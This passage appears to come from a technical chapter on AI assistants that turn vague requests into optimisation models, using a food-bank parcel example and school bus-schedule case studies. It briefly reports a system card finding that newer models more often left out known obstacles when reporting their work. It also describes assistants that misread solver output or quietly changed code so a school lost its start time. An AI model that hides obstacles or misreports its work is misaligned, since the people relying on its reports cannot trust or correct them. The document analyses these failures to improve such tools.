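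If the manager wants to serve as many households as possible, the survey of area B doesn't need updating as long as at least 40 households there need a parcel. The count in A matters a great deal, because if it is 500, no parcels are left for B. Under equal shares, all four numbers affect the plan. Under the third reading, the two costs change the total cost but not the deliveries. The assistant should therefore settle the goal before collecting data, or it may try the manager's patience by asking for numbers that make no difference.

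The direction of an error also matters. If the food bank plans with $10 for a parcel in B and the real cost is $5, it ends the week with $200 unspent, which could have served 40 more households. If it plans with $5 and the real cost is $10, the 80 parcels bring the total bill to $2,400, which it can't pay.

Sometimes the assistant doesn't need the exact figure. The manager may not know whether a parcel costs $9 or $11 in B, but surely knows that it costs more than the $4 charged in A. As long as parcels cost more in B, supplying everyone in A first and spending the rest in B serves the most households. A driver who can buy parcels for B until the money runs out can follow this rule without knowing the exact price in advance.

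Repeating these calculations takes little effort if the model and its data are separate. ORPilot can save a finished model as a file that refers to the data tables, so a user can change a cost and solve again without using the language model, which might otherwise alter something else.

### Asking about guessed numbers

*SAILOR* describes a system that finds guessed numbers automatically. A language model first turns the request into solver code and lists the numbers it had to supply. A separate program then compares every number in the code with the request, counting those that appear there as known and the rest as guessed. This is a useful check on the language model's own list, but the program doesn't recognise "forty" as 40, and it could count a guess as known if the guess happens to equal some other number in the request.

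For each guess, the system assumes a bell curve centred on the guessed value, with a range from a hundredth of that value to a hundred times it. It considers asking for the exact value, asking whether the value is above or below some threshold, or asking the user to confirm an estimate. Each question gets the score

score(q) = ΔH(q) × (0.5 + 0.5s),

where ΔH(q) is the expected reduction in entropy, the measure of uncertainty from the discussion of choosing questions. The importance s runs from 0 to 1 and comes from the solver. It depends mainly on how much the optimal value changes when the number changes. The rest depends on whether the number appears in a limit that the plan has reached, and on how much relaxing that limit would improve the result. The system asks the question with the highest score, puts the answer into the code, solves again and repeats.

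The importance score can be high for a number that doesn't affect the choice of plan, as the third reading above shows. If a parcel in B costs $5 instead of $10, the lowest cost falls from $1,800 to $1,300, so the number looks important, but the plan stays the same. A manager who has to pay the bill will want to know this number, but its value of information for choosing between plans is zero.

To test the system, its developers took complete problems, found the numbers that most influenced the solution and replaced them with vague phrases. In one problem, "50 skilled workers" became "skilled workers on staff". They tested the system on 1,723 problems from seven test sets and counted an answer as exact if its optimal value was within 0.01 per cent of the reference.

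| Test set | Problems | Exact without questions | Exact with questions | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4LP | 178 | 16.3% | 87.6% | 1.4 |
| Mamo, easier part | 652 | 34.2% | 79.8% | 1.5 |
| NL4Opt | 228 | 13.2% | 78.1% | 1.4 |
| ReSocratic | 396 | 13.1% | 77.9% | 1.8 |
| IndustryOR | 41 | 15.0% | 64.3% | 2.4 |
| ComplexOR | 18 | 5.6% | 50.0% | 1.9 |
| Mamo, harder part | 210 | 5.7% | 27.0% | 5.7 |

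Asking questions helped everywhere, which is unsurprising because the answers contain the missing numbers. Using the solver to rank the questions made no clear difference. The average across the seven sets was 66.4 per cent with solver ranking and 66.1 per cent without it, and the released version has it turned off.

The order of questions may still matter, because ranking had little room to help here. The formula gives the most important number at most twice the weight of the least important one. The developers had also hidden only influential numbers, so the ranking had few trivial ones to move down the list. And the system could ask up to 30 questions but usually needed fewer than three, so most of the missing numbers would have come up eventually in any order. Ranking should help most when a manager will answer only two of ten possible questions.

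The choice of language model had a much larger effect. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the code instead of GPT-5.3-Codex, the exact rate fell from 87.6 to 44.4 per cent on NL4LP and from 64.3 to 9.5 per cent on IndustryOR. An optimisation model with the wrong constraints is still wrong even if its numbers are correct. On the harder part of Mamo, the system was right only 46 per cent of the time even when the problem text was complete.

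Real users would also be less helpful than the simulated one, which always gave the exact value, even when asked only whether the number was above or below a threshold. They may give a rough figure, mix up units or not know. And an exact score doesn't guarantee the right plan. If the assistant believed that 380 households in A needed a parcel and that a parcel in B cost $8, it would send 380 parcels to A and 60 to B. This plan reaches 440 households in total, the same as the correct plan, so the test would count it as exact.

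### Better numbers and better calculations

Duan and colleagues simulated the user more realistically. They asked 66 people to play store managers in conversation with a chatbot, collected 1,184 exchanges, and trained a small language model to imitate the replies, including the rough estimates and omissions. They then ran conversations between this simulated manager and each of two systems about 70 made-up inventory problems. One system was their own assistant, which passes its completed table to a program that searches for a good ordering policy. The other was GPT-4o, which proposed a policy without a solver.

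The assistant's policies cost 32.1 per cent less on average and were cheaper in 68 of the 70 cases. Duan and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the exact parameters with no conversation. Its policies did not improve significantly, and the assistant's were still 33.4 per cent cheaper.

In one case, GPT-4o stated that the shop could hold at most 80 items but recommended reordering whenever stock fell to 89. When given the exact parameters, it stayed within the limit, but its policy was still poor because it estimated the reorder point by a rule of thumb. Complete data are therefore of limited use without a reliable method of calculation.

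Duan and colleagues' experiment can't support their claim that larger language models won't close this gap. They tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without access to a solver, while current models can write and run solver code themselves. They also didn't run their own assistant with the exact parameters, which would have shown how much the simulated manager's vague answers worsened its results.

### Numbers that nobody can supply

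Some parameters aren't in any record, and the person can't state them either. The assistant may be able to work them out from a question that the person can answer. A shop manager may have no idea what it costs to run out of an item, but can probably say how often that would be acceptable. Suppose each unsold item costs h to store and each unmet sale costs p. In a simple model with one order per period, let F be the chance that the stock is enough. One more item would go unsold with probability F and prevent a lost sale with probability 1 − F, so at the best stock level the two effects balance:

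F × h = (1 − F) × p, which gives F = p/(p + h).

If the manager accepts running out in one period out of ten, F is 0.9 and p is nine times h. If the manager accepts one in five, p is four times h. Most of the shops that Duan and colleagues simulated fall between these two values.

When even this fails, the assistant should use a range, because a single plausible value hides the uncertainty. The airline costs that OpenAI's models invented for the test problems in *OptiMind* are an example. The range can come from past records, from similar organisations or from the person ("What is the least it could cost, and the most?").

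Robust optimisation looks for the best plan that stays within the rules for every value in the range. Suppose a parcel in B costs between $7.50 and $12.50. The plan must be affordable at the highest cost, so the budget rule becomes 4xA + 12.5xB ≤ 2,000, and the best plan serves 400 households in A and 32 in B. If the cost turns out to be $10, planning for the highest cost will have left $80 unspent, which could have served eight more households.

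Planning for the worst value of several uncertain numbers at once can be too cautious. If a parcel in A might also cost anything from $3.75 to $4.25, a plan that is safe at both highest prices sends only 24 parcels to B. The assistant could instead assume that at most one of the prices reaches its maximum. It then needs two budget rules, 4.25xA + 10xB ≤ 2,000 and 4xA + 12.5xB ≤ 2,000, and the plan becomes 400 parcels to A and 30 to B. A limit on how many numbers can go wrong together is often called a budget of uncertainty. It is a poor assumption if the prices have a common cause. For example, higher fuel costs could push both to their maximum, and the food bank would then overspend by $75.

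The width of the range matters too. SAILOR's starting range for a guess of $10 goes up to $1,000. This may be adequate for ranking questions, but a food bank that had to be able to afford $1,000 parcels would send none to B.

Scenarios are easier than ranges to discuss with a manager, because each one describes a week that could happen. Suppose the food bank has to pack parcels before sign-ups close, and between 350 and 500 households in A usually ask for one. Unclaimed parcels go to waste. The table shows how many households each plan would serve.

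| Parcels (A, B) | 350 in need in A | 400 in need | 500 in need | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350, 60 | 410 | 410 | 410 | 410 | 90 |
| 400, 40 | 390 | 440 | 440 | 423 | 60 |
| 440, 24 | 374 | 424 | 464 | 421 | 36 |
| 500, 0 | 350 | 400 | 500 | 417 | 60 |

Regret is the number of additional households the food bank would have served if it had known the need in advance. If the three weeks are equally likely, 400 and 40 gives the best average result. A manager who wants the best result in the worst week should choose 350 and 60, and one who wants to keep the largest regret small should choose 440 and 24. The choice between these aims can't be made from the data, so the manager has to be asked, and area B will get 24, 40 or 60 parcels depending on the answer.

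Waiting may be better than any of these plans. If sign-ups close on Wednesday and the van leaves on Thursday, the assistant could suggest packing on Wednesday evening, when the number is known.

### Telling the person what is missing

All of this depends on the assistant admitting that it doesn't have a number. OpenAI's system card for two models released in November 2026, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that they did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For a formalising assistant, a missing cost table would be such an obstacle. If the assistant guessed the costs without saying so, its plan would look as finished as one based on the table.

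Instructions can also determine when the model should guess. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* summarises OpenAI's suggested wording, under which the model makes reasonable, reversible assumptions, states them and keeps working, but stops and asks when it is blocked or when the decision belongs to the user. Developers can also let the model ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The food bank's assistant could ask the manager about delivery costs in B and read the sign-up list while it waits.

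If the assistant gets no answer, it should state its guess as it would any other assumption: "I could not find delivery costs for area B, so I used my own estimate of $10 a parcel. If the real cost is $12.50, this plan will be $100 over budget."

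## Showing trial plans to people

Suppose the manager decides to serve as many households as possible, and the assistant presents the best plan, with 400 parcels in area A and 40 in area B. The manager sees the 40 and says, "But I promised the volunteers in B at least 60." The assistant had asked about fairness, costs and next week's budget, but not about promises, and the manager hadn't thought of this one.

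Adding the promise to the model changes the best plan to 350 parcels in A and 60 in B, and the total falls from 440 households to 410. The assistant should also mention this drop of 30 households, because the manager may want to discuss it with the volunteers.

To answer an open question, people have to search their memory with little help, whereas the manager can easily compare the number 40 with the number promised. The students in Bond and colleagues' studies likewise recognised many objectives they had failed to list. A plan also shows what a goal means in practice, in this case that most households in B get no parcel.

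Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer (2025) report in *Optimization Meets Participation* that people also often struggle to state their preferences for school attendance zones before they have seen feasible ones. Their method therefore alternates between generating zones and collecting reactions.

### Preferences that form during the choice

The promise existed before the manager saw the plan, but some preferences may not exist until a person has to choose. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet set a higher selling price on the second bet. If they had held a fixed value for each bet, their choices and prices would have agreed. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference while answering, so the way someone asks can change the answer. John Payne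 and James Bettman, who studied consumer decisions, found that people also change how they choose. With many options or little time, they tend to stop weighing everything and reject any option that fails on one important feature.

*I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviews this research and compares preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, since people build them instead of digging them up. It also cites evidence that after people choose an option, they value its features more and those of the rejected options less. A manager may therefore like any plan better after approving it.

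This makes the first plan important. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can act as an anchor, pulling later estimates towards it. A trial plan is a stronger anchor because it looks like a recommendation. If the manager starts from 40 parcels for B and asks for "a bit more", they might stop at 70, which serves 395 households. If the same manager starts from the equal-share plan of 222 and 111, they might ask to serve a few more households and stop at 250 and 100, which serves 350.

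The first plan also affects what the manager remembers. If the assistant had first shown the plan with 222 and 111 parcels, area B would have received far more than 60, and the manager might never have mentioned the promise. If the manager had then asked for the largest possible total, the solver would have gone back to giving area B 40 parcels.

Showing both plans side by side would probably help with both problems. The assistant can also ask whether a person's reaction is based on something already agreed or on how the plan compares with the other one. A promise of 60 parcels means 60 whichever plan comes first, but the amount someone means by "a bit more" depends on which plan they saw first.

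### Boston's start times

In late 2017 the Boston School Committee approved a policy of later starts for secondary schools and earlier finishes for elementary schools. The district then released a timetable that an algorithm had produced. The team behind it, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had already helped the district cut its bus fleet by 7 per cent that summer.

The timetable did well on the stated goals. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, the timetable would have saved $12 million a year, cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74 to 6 per cent, and cut the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent.

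Families looked at the times for their own schools. The radio station WBUR (2017) reported that 105 of the city's 125 schools would get new times, with a median change of an hour. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) describes parents who may have accepted earlier elementary starts in principle but saw their own school move from 9:30 to 7:15. Some families would have had to manage three bus schedules. Others expected to pay more for after-school care, or had teenagers who would finish school too late for their jobs. The Regulatory Review also reports that more than 8,000 people signed a petition.

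On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that it had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

Chang had defended the timetable as fairer. GBH, the local public broadcaster, reported his figures in *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017). Under the existing schedule, 10 per cent of white elementary students started before 8:00, compared with 31 per cent of black and 27 per cent of Latino students. Under the new one, just under half of each group would have done so. This would have made the groups equal, but with more early starts in all three. People who had agreed that start times should be fair could easily have disagreed about that result.

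*Bus Routing Optimization* attributes the opposition to the size of the changes, while a later account by researchers who worked with San Francisco's schools attributes it to people feeling excluded from the process. A tighter limit on disruption would address the first problem, and involving people earlier would address the second. Boston's experience doesn't show which problem caused the opposition, because families faced large changes and also had little time to influence them.

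Protests also give an uneven picture of what people want. GBH described the parents at one meeting as mostly white, and white families had the fewest early starts to begin with. Parents in other neighbourhoods also objected, but the teachers' union pointed out that the withdrawal was bad for schools that started at 9:30 and finished after 4:10. Similarly, if the food bank showed its plan only to the volunteers in B, it would hear about the promise of 60 parcels but not about the 50 households in A that lose theirs.

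### San Francisco's spreadsheet

Three years later, San Francisco's school district had to change its start times to comply with a new state law. It asked for help from Arthur Delarue, who had worked on Boston's algorithm as a doctoral student. *Optimization for School Schedules*, an article from UVA Darden, the business school where he now teaches, explains what his team did differently.

They aimed for timetables that were good enough, not a single best one. A simpler estimate of transport costs let them produce a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good timetables and built a Google spreadsheet tool. Policymakers ticked boxes to set conditions, and the tool found the best timetables that met them. By April 2021 the district had new school times.

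Delarue, Lian and Martin (2026), in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, treat the task as a problem of cooperation as well as computation. Policymakers know the goals and rules but rely on researchers, who don't know the policy, to solve the model. Lian calls this a chicken-and-egg dilemma. If every new idea has to go back and forth between the two groups, both spend much of their time waiting. The team concluded that districts gain more from better interactive tools than from faster algorithms. Their own tool still needed a fast algorithm, because at 30 minutes per timetable a two-hour meeting could cover only four.

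*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* reports that all 133 schools changed their schedules in 2021 and that the district saves more than $5 million a year on transport. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, adds that a majority of the elementary school families and staff surveyed approved. *Surprise?* (2023), a research summary from Georgia Tech, shows that families' approval was mild, averaging 3.26 on a satisfaction scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is very satisfied. Group averages ranged from 2.90 among American Indian or Alaskan Native families to 3.68 among Pacific Islander families.

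San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. The law required a change, and families' routines were already unsettled because the schools were teaching online and planning to reopen that autumn. The spreadsheet may be why San Francisco succeeded, but one success under these conditions can't prove it. Both the Darden article and the press release describe the tool's users as policymakers and district leaders, so the case is better evidence for showing trial plans to people who run schools than for showing them to parents.

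### 436 simulated stakeholders

A city can adopt only one timetable, so nobody can observe what would have happened with a different process. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) made repeated comparisons possible by simulating the people. They used a reduced version of the San Francisco problem, which Martin had also worked on. An assistant assigns ten schools to start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible schedules.

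Each simulated stakeholder is a language model that plays a parent, principal, administrator or transport coordinator. It has a hidden utility function, a formula for how much it likes a schedule:

U = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃.

Here f₁ is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on when the stakeholder's own school starts. The second term, f₂, is 1 if the largest number of students starting at the same time stays within a limit, and 0 otherwise. The third, f₃, is 1 if the average change from current start times stays within another limit. The weights add up to 1. Both the weights and the limits differ between stakeholders.

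The researchers created 109 such functions and gave each to four stakeholders. Two of the four spoke vaguely ("mornings are hard for families"), and two spoke precisely and named numbers. Within each pair, one could find out only whether a schedule was the best attainable, while the other could also find out which of its wishes the schedule met. Each of the 436 stakeholders talked to eight versions of the assistant, for a total of 3,488 conversations.

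A conversation could last up to 20 turns and counted as a success if any schedule in it reached the stakeholder's highest attainable utility. The table gives the success rates of the best-equipped assistant, running on GPT-4.1.

| | Vague speakers | Precise speakers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 15.6% | 17.9% | 16.7% |
| One exchange, with the stakeholder told to share everything | 19.3% | 33.5% | 26.3% |
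| Full conversation | 56.9% | 73.4% | 65.1% |

The starting schedule was already the best one for 8.3 per cent of the stakeholders. Telling stakeholders to share everything at once helped precise speakers much more than vague ones, who still avoided numbers. But even precise speakers did far better in a conversation. Drossman and colleagues attribute this to wishes that come up only after a stakeholder sees a schedule. For example, someone might ask for a later start, then begin to worry about crowded buses only when the new schedule puts too many students in one slot.

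Part of the gap may exist simply because a conversation gives the assistant more attempts. It ran the solver about six times per conversation, and the researchers counted the best schedule it found. Six independent attempts, each with a 16.7 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once 67 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a stakeholder with unusual wishes might reject all six. Still, a fairer comparison would have let the assistant offer six schedules after a single message.

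The type of feedback mattered most for vague speakers. With the best-equipped assistant, they succeeded 44.0 per cent of the time when they could tell only whether a schedule was the best, and 69.7 per cent when they also knew which wishes it met. Precise speakers succeeded 70.6 per cent of the time with the more limited feedback. A manager who can't give numbers may therefore do nearly as well as one who can, if the assistant makes it easy to see what is wrong with a plan. For the food bank, the assistant would list the parcels, the unserved households and the cost for each area beside the total.

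### What the assistant needed

Drossman and colleagues compared four designs, all using GPT-4.1.

| Design | Success rate | Average share of the highest attainable utility | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot that writes its own code | 31.4% | 0.81 | 8.8 |
| With a prepared prompt describing the problem and a basic model | 50.2% | 0.84 | 6.3 |
| With the solver's results also turned into a readable schedule | 54.8% | 0.88 | 6.1 |
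| With fixed tools instead of free code | 65.1% | 0.93 | 6.5 |

The general chatbot often tried schedules one by one instead of building an optimisation model. This works tolerably for ten schools but would be unworkable for a large district. The second design also used a different programming language and ran the solver automatically, so the prompt may not account for all of the first improvement.

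Without readable results, the assistant sometimes misread the solver's output and showed the stakeholder a schedule that the solver had never produced. The stakeholder's reaction was then useless because it was about the wrong plan.

Letting the assistant write code freely caused errors that a stakeholder was unlikely to notice. In one conversation, the assistant suggested testing what would happen if some schools had no start time. The simulated principal agreed, and the assistant changed the code so that the schedule could omit a preschool called McCoppin. The fixed tools prevent this because they can only set or forbid a school's start time, change the weight of a goal, limit a goal or remove an earlier condition.

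Precise speech helped only if the assistant could use it. With the general chatbot, vague speakers succeeded 31.2 per cent of the time and precise speakers 31.6 per cent. With fixed tools, the difference was more than 16 percentage points.

Newer models reduced the advantage of the specialised design but did not remove it.

| Language model | General chatbot | Prepared prompt, readable results and fixed tools |
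|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.0% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5 | 44.7% | 63.3% |

GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4.1, even though it ran the solver twice as often. This may be because the researchers had designed the prompt and tools for GPT-4.1. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the gap may be smaller with today's models.

### A parent who wanted an earlier start

One conversation shows what a success in this test can look like. A simulated parent wanted a preschool called Ortega, which currently starts at 9:20, to start as early as possible. The parent's hidden formula gave more weight to keeping the average change within 11.5 minutes and the largest group starting together below 2,500 students. These are the schedules the parent saw, with the utility of each:

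| Ortega starts | Average change | Largest group starting together | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 (starting schedule) | 8.5 minutes | 2,565 | 0.416 |
| 7:50 | 19.5 minutes | 2,453 | 0.584 |
| 8:40 | 11.5 minutes | 2,565 | 0.542 |
| 8:40 | 14.5 minutes | 2,560 | 0.126 |
| 9:30 | 11.5 minutes | 2,453 | 0.748 |

The last schedule gives this parent the highest utility possible, so the conversation counts as a success, even though Ortega starts later than it does now. Drossman and colleagues see this as the parent discovering what matters most to them. The formula confirms this for a simulated parent, but a real parent in the same conversation could equally have given up after hearing several times that an early start would cause trouble for everyone else.

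The assistant also misinformed the parent. It raised the limit on the average change to 16 and then to 20 minutes, got the same schedule both times, and reported that the extra flexibility did not reduce the largest group any further. But with Ortega at 8:40, swapping the times of two middle schools, Everett and Lick, would have cut the largest group to 2,470, with an average change of 17.5 minutes. The solver had returned the schedule with the best weighted total, and the assistant wrongly assumed that no allowed schedule had a smaller largest group. This parent lost nothing, because the swap was worth only 0.458, but a parent who cared more about the early start might have chosen it.

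When someone asks how high or low a number can go, the assistant should have the solver optimise that number directly. Otherwise the person may give up on a request that the plan could have met.

### People scheduling real meetings

Lawless and colleagues studied how real people react to proposals. They first asked 64 employees of a large technology company to keep a diary of the meetings they scheduled in a week. For each of 114 meetings, the participants wrote a request as if to a chatbot, looked at the times that an ordinary calendar program suggested, and noted any further preferences. Of the initial requests, 57 per cent left out the length of the meeting and 28 per cent left out the time frame.

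The suggestions prompted 211 further preferences. Just over half concerned the day or the hour, but others involved breaks, rooms, school runs or which colleagues had to attend. Much of this information was missing from the calendars. For example, one participant noted that a colleague's actual working hours differed from those shown.

The researchers then built MeetMate, an assistant that uses a language model to turn such comments into conditions and searches for times that fit. Ten of the diary participants tried it in a fictitious company. One said throughout the session that they wanted the first time when everyone was free, but at the end rejected the idea of a late-afternoon meeting after a 7 a.m. start. Another wanted a 15-minute break after two hours of meetings, then described several situations where they would skip it. Seven of the ten preferred to see several suggestions at once,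 and one said that comparing imperfect options could help find a compromise.

While these participants used the system, the language model also made 14 errors, including code that reversed a condition such as "after 11am". One participant whose request for a meeting within 24 hours was reversed didn't suspect a bug and instead came up with an explanation of how the system counted time. Others reworded requests that the system had understood but couldn't carry out. Three participants overlooked the explanations that came with the suggestions, and one gave up on a task.

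MeetMate ran on a version of GPT-3, so a current assistant would make fewer such errors. The study was small, used mostly tasks that the researchers had deliberately made hard, and did not report success rates. It therefore can't show how often trial plans lead to better decisions, but it does show people revising what they had said they wanted and misreading a system that had made a mistake.

### What simulated users can show

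Unlike these participants, Drossman and colleagues' simulated stakeholders had complete preferences before the conversation began, with the value of every outcome listed in a table in their instructions. They could learn that a combination of wishes was impossible, but they could not change their minds about what mattered. They also could not remember a promise unless it was written into their instructions. The experiment therefore tests how well an assistant finds a fixed preference, not how it affects one that is still forming.

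They also judged schedules far more reliably than people do, because a tool calculated the exact utility of each schedule and indicated when no better one existed. Food bank managers have no such tool, and Zheng and colleagues found that people often accept faulty recommendations even with the requirements in front of them. Real users might therefore stop at a worse plan or keep looking after seeing the best one.

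Drossman and colleagues cite research in which language models convincingly imitated people with different personalities. But a model that sounds like a worried parent may not make decisions like one. Training a simulated user on real replies, as Duan and colleagues did with their store managers, makes the answers more lifelike, but a bad plan still has no consequences for the simulated user.

Simulated users are most useful for comparing designs under identical conditions. All 3,488 conversations cost about $800, and any researcher can repeat them with a new assistant. Simulated users are also good at exposing faults that don't depend on human psychology, such as a misread schedule or a school without a start time. I would trust the finding that fixed tools prevent such faults more than the 65.1 per cent figure, which depends on how the simulated stakeholders judge plans and when they stop.

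The researchers chose simulation partly because studies with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. A small study with people could still check the main result. If the gap between the general chatbot and the specialised assistant were as large for people as for simulated stakeholders, about 35 participants using each would probably be enough to detect it. The study would need a different measure of success, since real people have no hidden formula to score against. It could show participants their chosen plan a week later, unlabelled and next to two alternatives, and see whether they choose it again.

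## Checking and repairing the model

When the model includes the promise of 60 parcels, the solver returns 350 parcels for area A and 60 for area B. The assistant and the manager should check that the model is right before the van leaves.

### What a solver can confirm

A solver can confirm that the code runs, that at least one plan obeys every rule in the model, and that no other plan does better on the stated objective. This feedback helps an assistant a good deal. *PEARL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write a formulation, run it, read the solver's messages and revise it, for up to eight turns. The trained model, with 4 billion parameters, solved more test problems than the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2 did from a plain prompt.

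None of this shows that the model describes the problem the manager has in mind. PEARL's training rewarded answers that matched the known optimal value of each exercise. Lu and colleagues call this match a practical proxy, not a certificate of correct meaning. Their system also never asks the user questions. A food bank has no known optimal value to check against, and the solver reported 400 and 40 as optimal before the manager mentioned the promise.

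### Checks for the person who asked

Somebody who knows the food bank therefore has to check the model, and few managers can read constraints. The assistant can restate the model in plain words:

"This plan reaches as many households as possible this week with $2,000. Each household gets at most one parcel. Area B gets at least 60 parcels, even though that lowers the total. Beyond those 60, nothing in the model keeps the two areas equal, and unspent money counts for nothing."

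The last sentence covers what the model leaves out, which the manager can't see from the plan. The assistant should write the restatement from the finished code, not from the conversation, because a summary of the conversation would mention the 60 parcels even if the assistant had forgotten to put them in the code.

The assumptions come after the restatement, starting with those that could do the most damage if wrong. "I estimated $10 a parcel for area B" belongs near the top, because the plan spends the whole budget and any higher price would put it over. The assumption that parcels come in whole numbers can go in an appendix.

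Extreme cases are useful because the manager can predict the right answer without a computer. With $5,000, every household should get a parcel and $1,400 should be left over. If the assistant had forgotten the limit of one parcel per household, the model would send 1,100 parcels to area A, where only 400 households need one, and 60 to B. With $500, the model has no feasible plan, because the 60 parcels promised to B cost $600. The manager would presumably send whatever the food bank could afford, so the promise needs an exception for weeks when the budget is too small to meet it.

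Telling a manager only that the model is "infeasible" doesn't help. If the manager now also asks for at least 360 parcels in area A, the assistant could reply, "These three rules can't all hold: spend at most $2,000, send at least 60 parcels to B, and send at least 360 to A. The parcels would cost $2,040. You could raise the budget by $40, send 56 to B, or send 350 to A." Many solvers can find such a conflict automatically. They return an irreducible infeasible subsystem, which is a set of constraints that can't all hold but would no longer conflict if any one of them were dropped.

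The solver labels each constraint with the name it has in the code, so the assistant should use names such as "promise to volunteers in B" and record who set each rule. A model can contain several conflicts, and resolving one may expose another. The assistant shouldn't decide on its own to drop a rule to get an answer, since the manager may not be free to drop it either.

### Automatic audits

Language models can also check a formulation for errors before a person sees it. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system that compares the problem description, the mathematical model and the solver code. They first catalogued 83 types of error: 18 in objectives, 18 in variables, 31 in constraints and 16 in code. Some errors change a single symbol, for example turning "exactly one captain per flight" into "at least one". Others leave two parts of the model unconnected, for example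 allowing a warehouse to ship goods while it is closed.

Several types concern business rules that people in the trade take for granted. A crew roster may cover every flight and still be unusable because it ignores the minimum rest between shifts or has a crew starting work at the wrong airport. The fault does not show in the solver's output, because the cost and coverage look good. The food bank's limit of one parcel per household is such a rule.

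OptArgus has four specialists, one each for objectives, variables, constraints and code, and a coordinating agent that decides which of them should examine a case. The specialists report suspected errors and the evidence for them, and the coordinator can ask another specialist for a second opinion. A fixed procedure then removes duplicates and weak findings. Li and colleagues compared this system with a single agent that had the same catalogue and the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

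| Test | Single agent | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| 484 correct formulations: share with no false alarm | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| 1,266 formulations with a planted error: first finding in the right broad category | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| The same 1,266: first finding names the exact type of error | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| 6,292 formulations by 13 language models: F1 score for detecting any error | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty formulations the system catches, and a perfect detector scores 1. OptArgus improves most by raising fewer false alarms, but it still flags about one in seven correct formulations, so its report is best treated as a list of places to look for errors. These scores pool many kinds of error, so they don't include a separate detection rate for unstated business rules.

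A formulation can reach the right optimal value and still be wrong. In the same study, 4,788 of the 6,292 formulations reached the right value, but experts found errors in 580 of those, or 12 per cent. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31 per cent for ORLM, a small model trained specially for this task. A missing rule may not change the result for the numbers in the exercise, as with the food bank's one-parcel rule in a week with a small budget. Most accuracy figures for language models in this field count matching values, so they probably overstate how many formulations are correct.

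*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks both the formulation of a model and its solution. One language-model agent summarises the original description as a known type of problem, its variant and its particular rules. After another agent has written the optimisation model, a third summarises the model in the same form, and a fourth looks for differences between the two summaries. The system also solves the model, describes the solution in words, and has an agent look for absurdities. For a large problem, it can solve a small version instead, such as one with 10 warehouses and 20 customers. In one such test, the solution had a closed warehouse supplying 90 units to a customer, which showed that the model lacked a constraint allowing only open warehouses to supply customers.

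Liu and colleagues measured what share of the real errors in language models' formulations each side caught.

| Type of error | Caught by comparing summaries | Caught by reading the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 83% | 95% |
| Constraints | 67% | 79% |
| Objective | 89% | 94% |
| Parameters | Not reported | 72% |

Between 75 and 97 per cent of the alarms were right, depending on the check and the type of error. Both checks caught fewer constraint errors than errors in variables or the objective. An agent that reads only the solution may overlook a missing constraint because the solution can still look sensible. In another test, on 30 correct models and 270 deliberately altered ones, 83 to 93 per cent of the alarms were right, but a checker that flagged every model would have scored 90 per cent.

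The checks improved the system's answers. With GPT-4o-mini, the full procedure, which also includes a repair step, found the right optimal value for 64.3 per cent of problems across five test sets, compared with 32.7 per cent for the model alone. On IndustryOR, accuracy fell from 45 to 29 per cent without the comparison of summaries and to 41 per cent without the check on the solution.

Neither system could have discovered the promise to area B, because both check a formulation against the description, and the manager's description didn't include the promise. An auditor can supply minimum rest times because they are common knowledge, but it can't supply a promise that one manager made to a few volunteers.

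### What a correction leaves open

Suppose the manager had never explained the promise, but had simply looked at the first plan, replaced the 40 with 60 and asked the assistant to adjust the rest. The assistant would know which plan the manager wanted this week without knowing why. At least four rules would turn 400 and 40 into 350 and 60, and they give different plans when circumstances change. (In each cell, the first number is for area A.)

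| Possible rule | This week | 300 households in need in B | Budget of $2,500 | Parcels in B cost $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60 parcels for B | 350, 60 | 350, 60 | 400, 90 | 400, 80 |
| At least 30% of the need in B | 350, 60 | 275, 90 | 400, 90 | 400, 80 |
| At least $600 spent in B | 350, 60 | 350, 60 | 400, 90 | 350, 120 |
| At most 350 parcels for A | 350, 60 | 350, 60 | 350, 110 | 350, 120 |

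The manager's approval of this week's plan therefore doesn't show which rule belongs in the model. The assistant can ask, "Why 60?" If the answer is vague, it can ask about a week in which the most likely interpretations would give different plans, such as "If 300 households in B needed a parcel, would you send 60 there, or 90 and serve 75 fewer in A?" An assistant that adopted the first rule without asking could be right for months and then underserve area B when need there rises.

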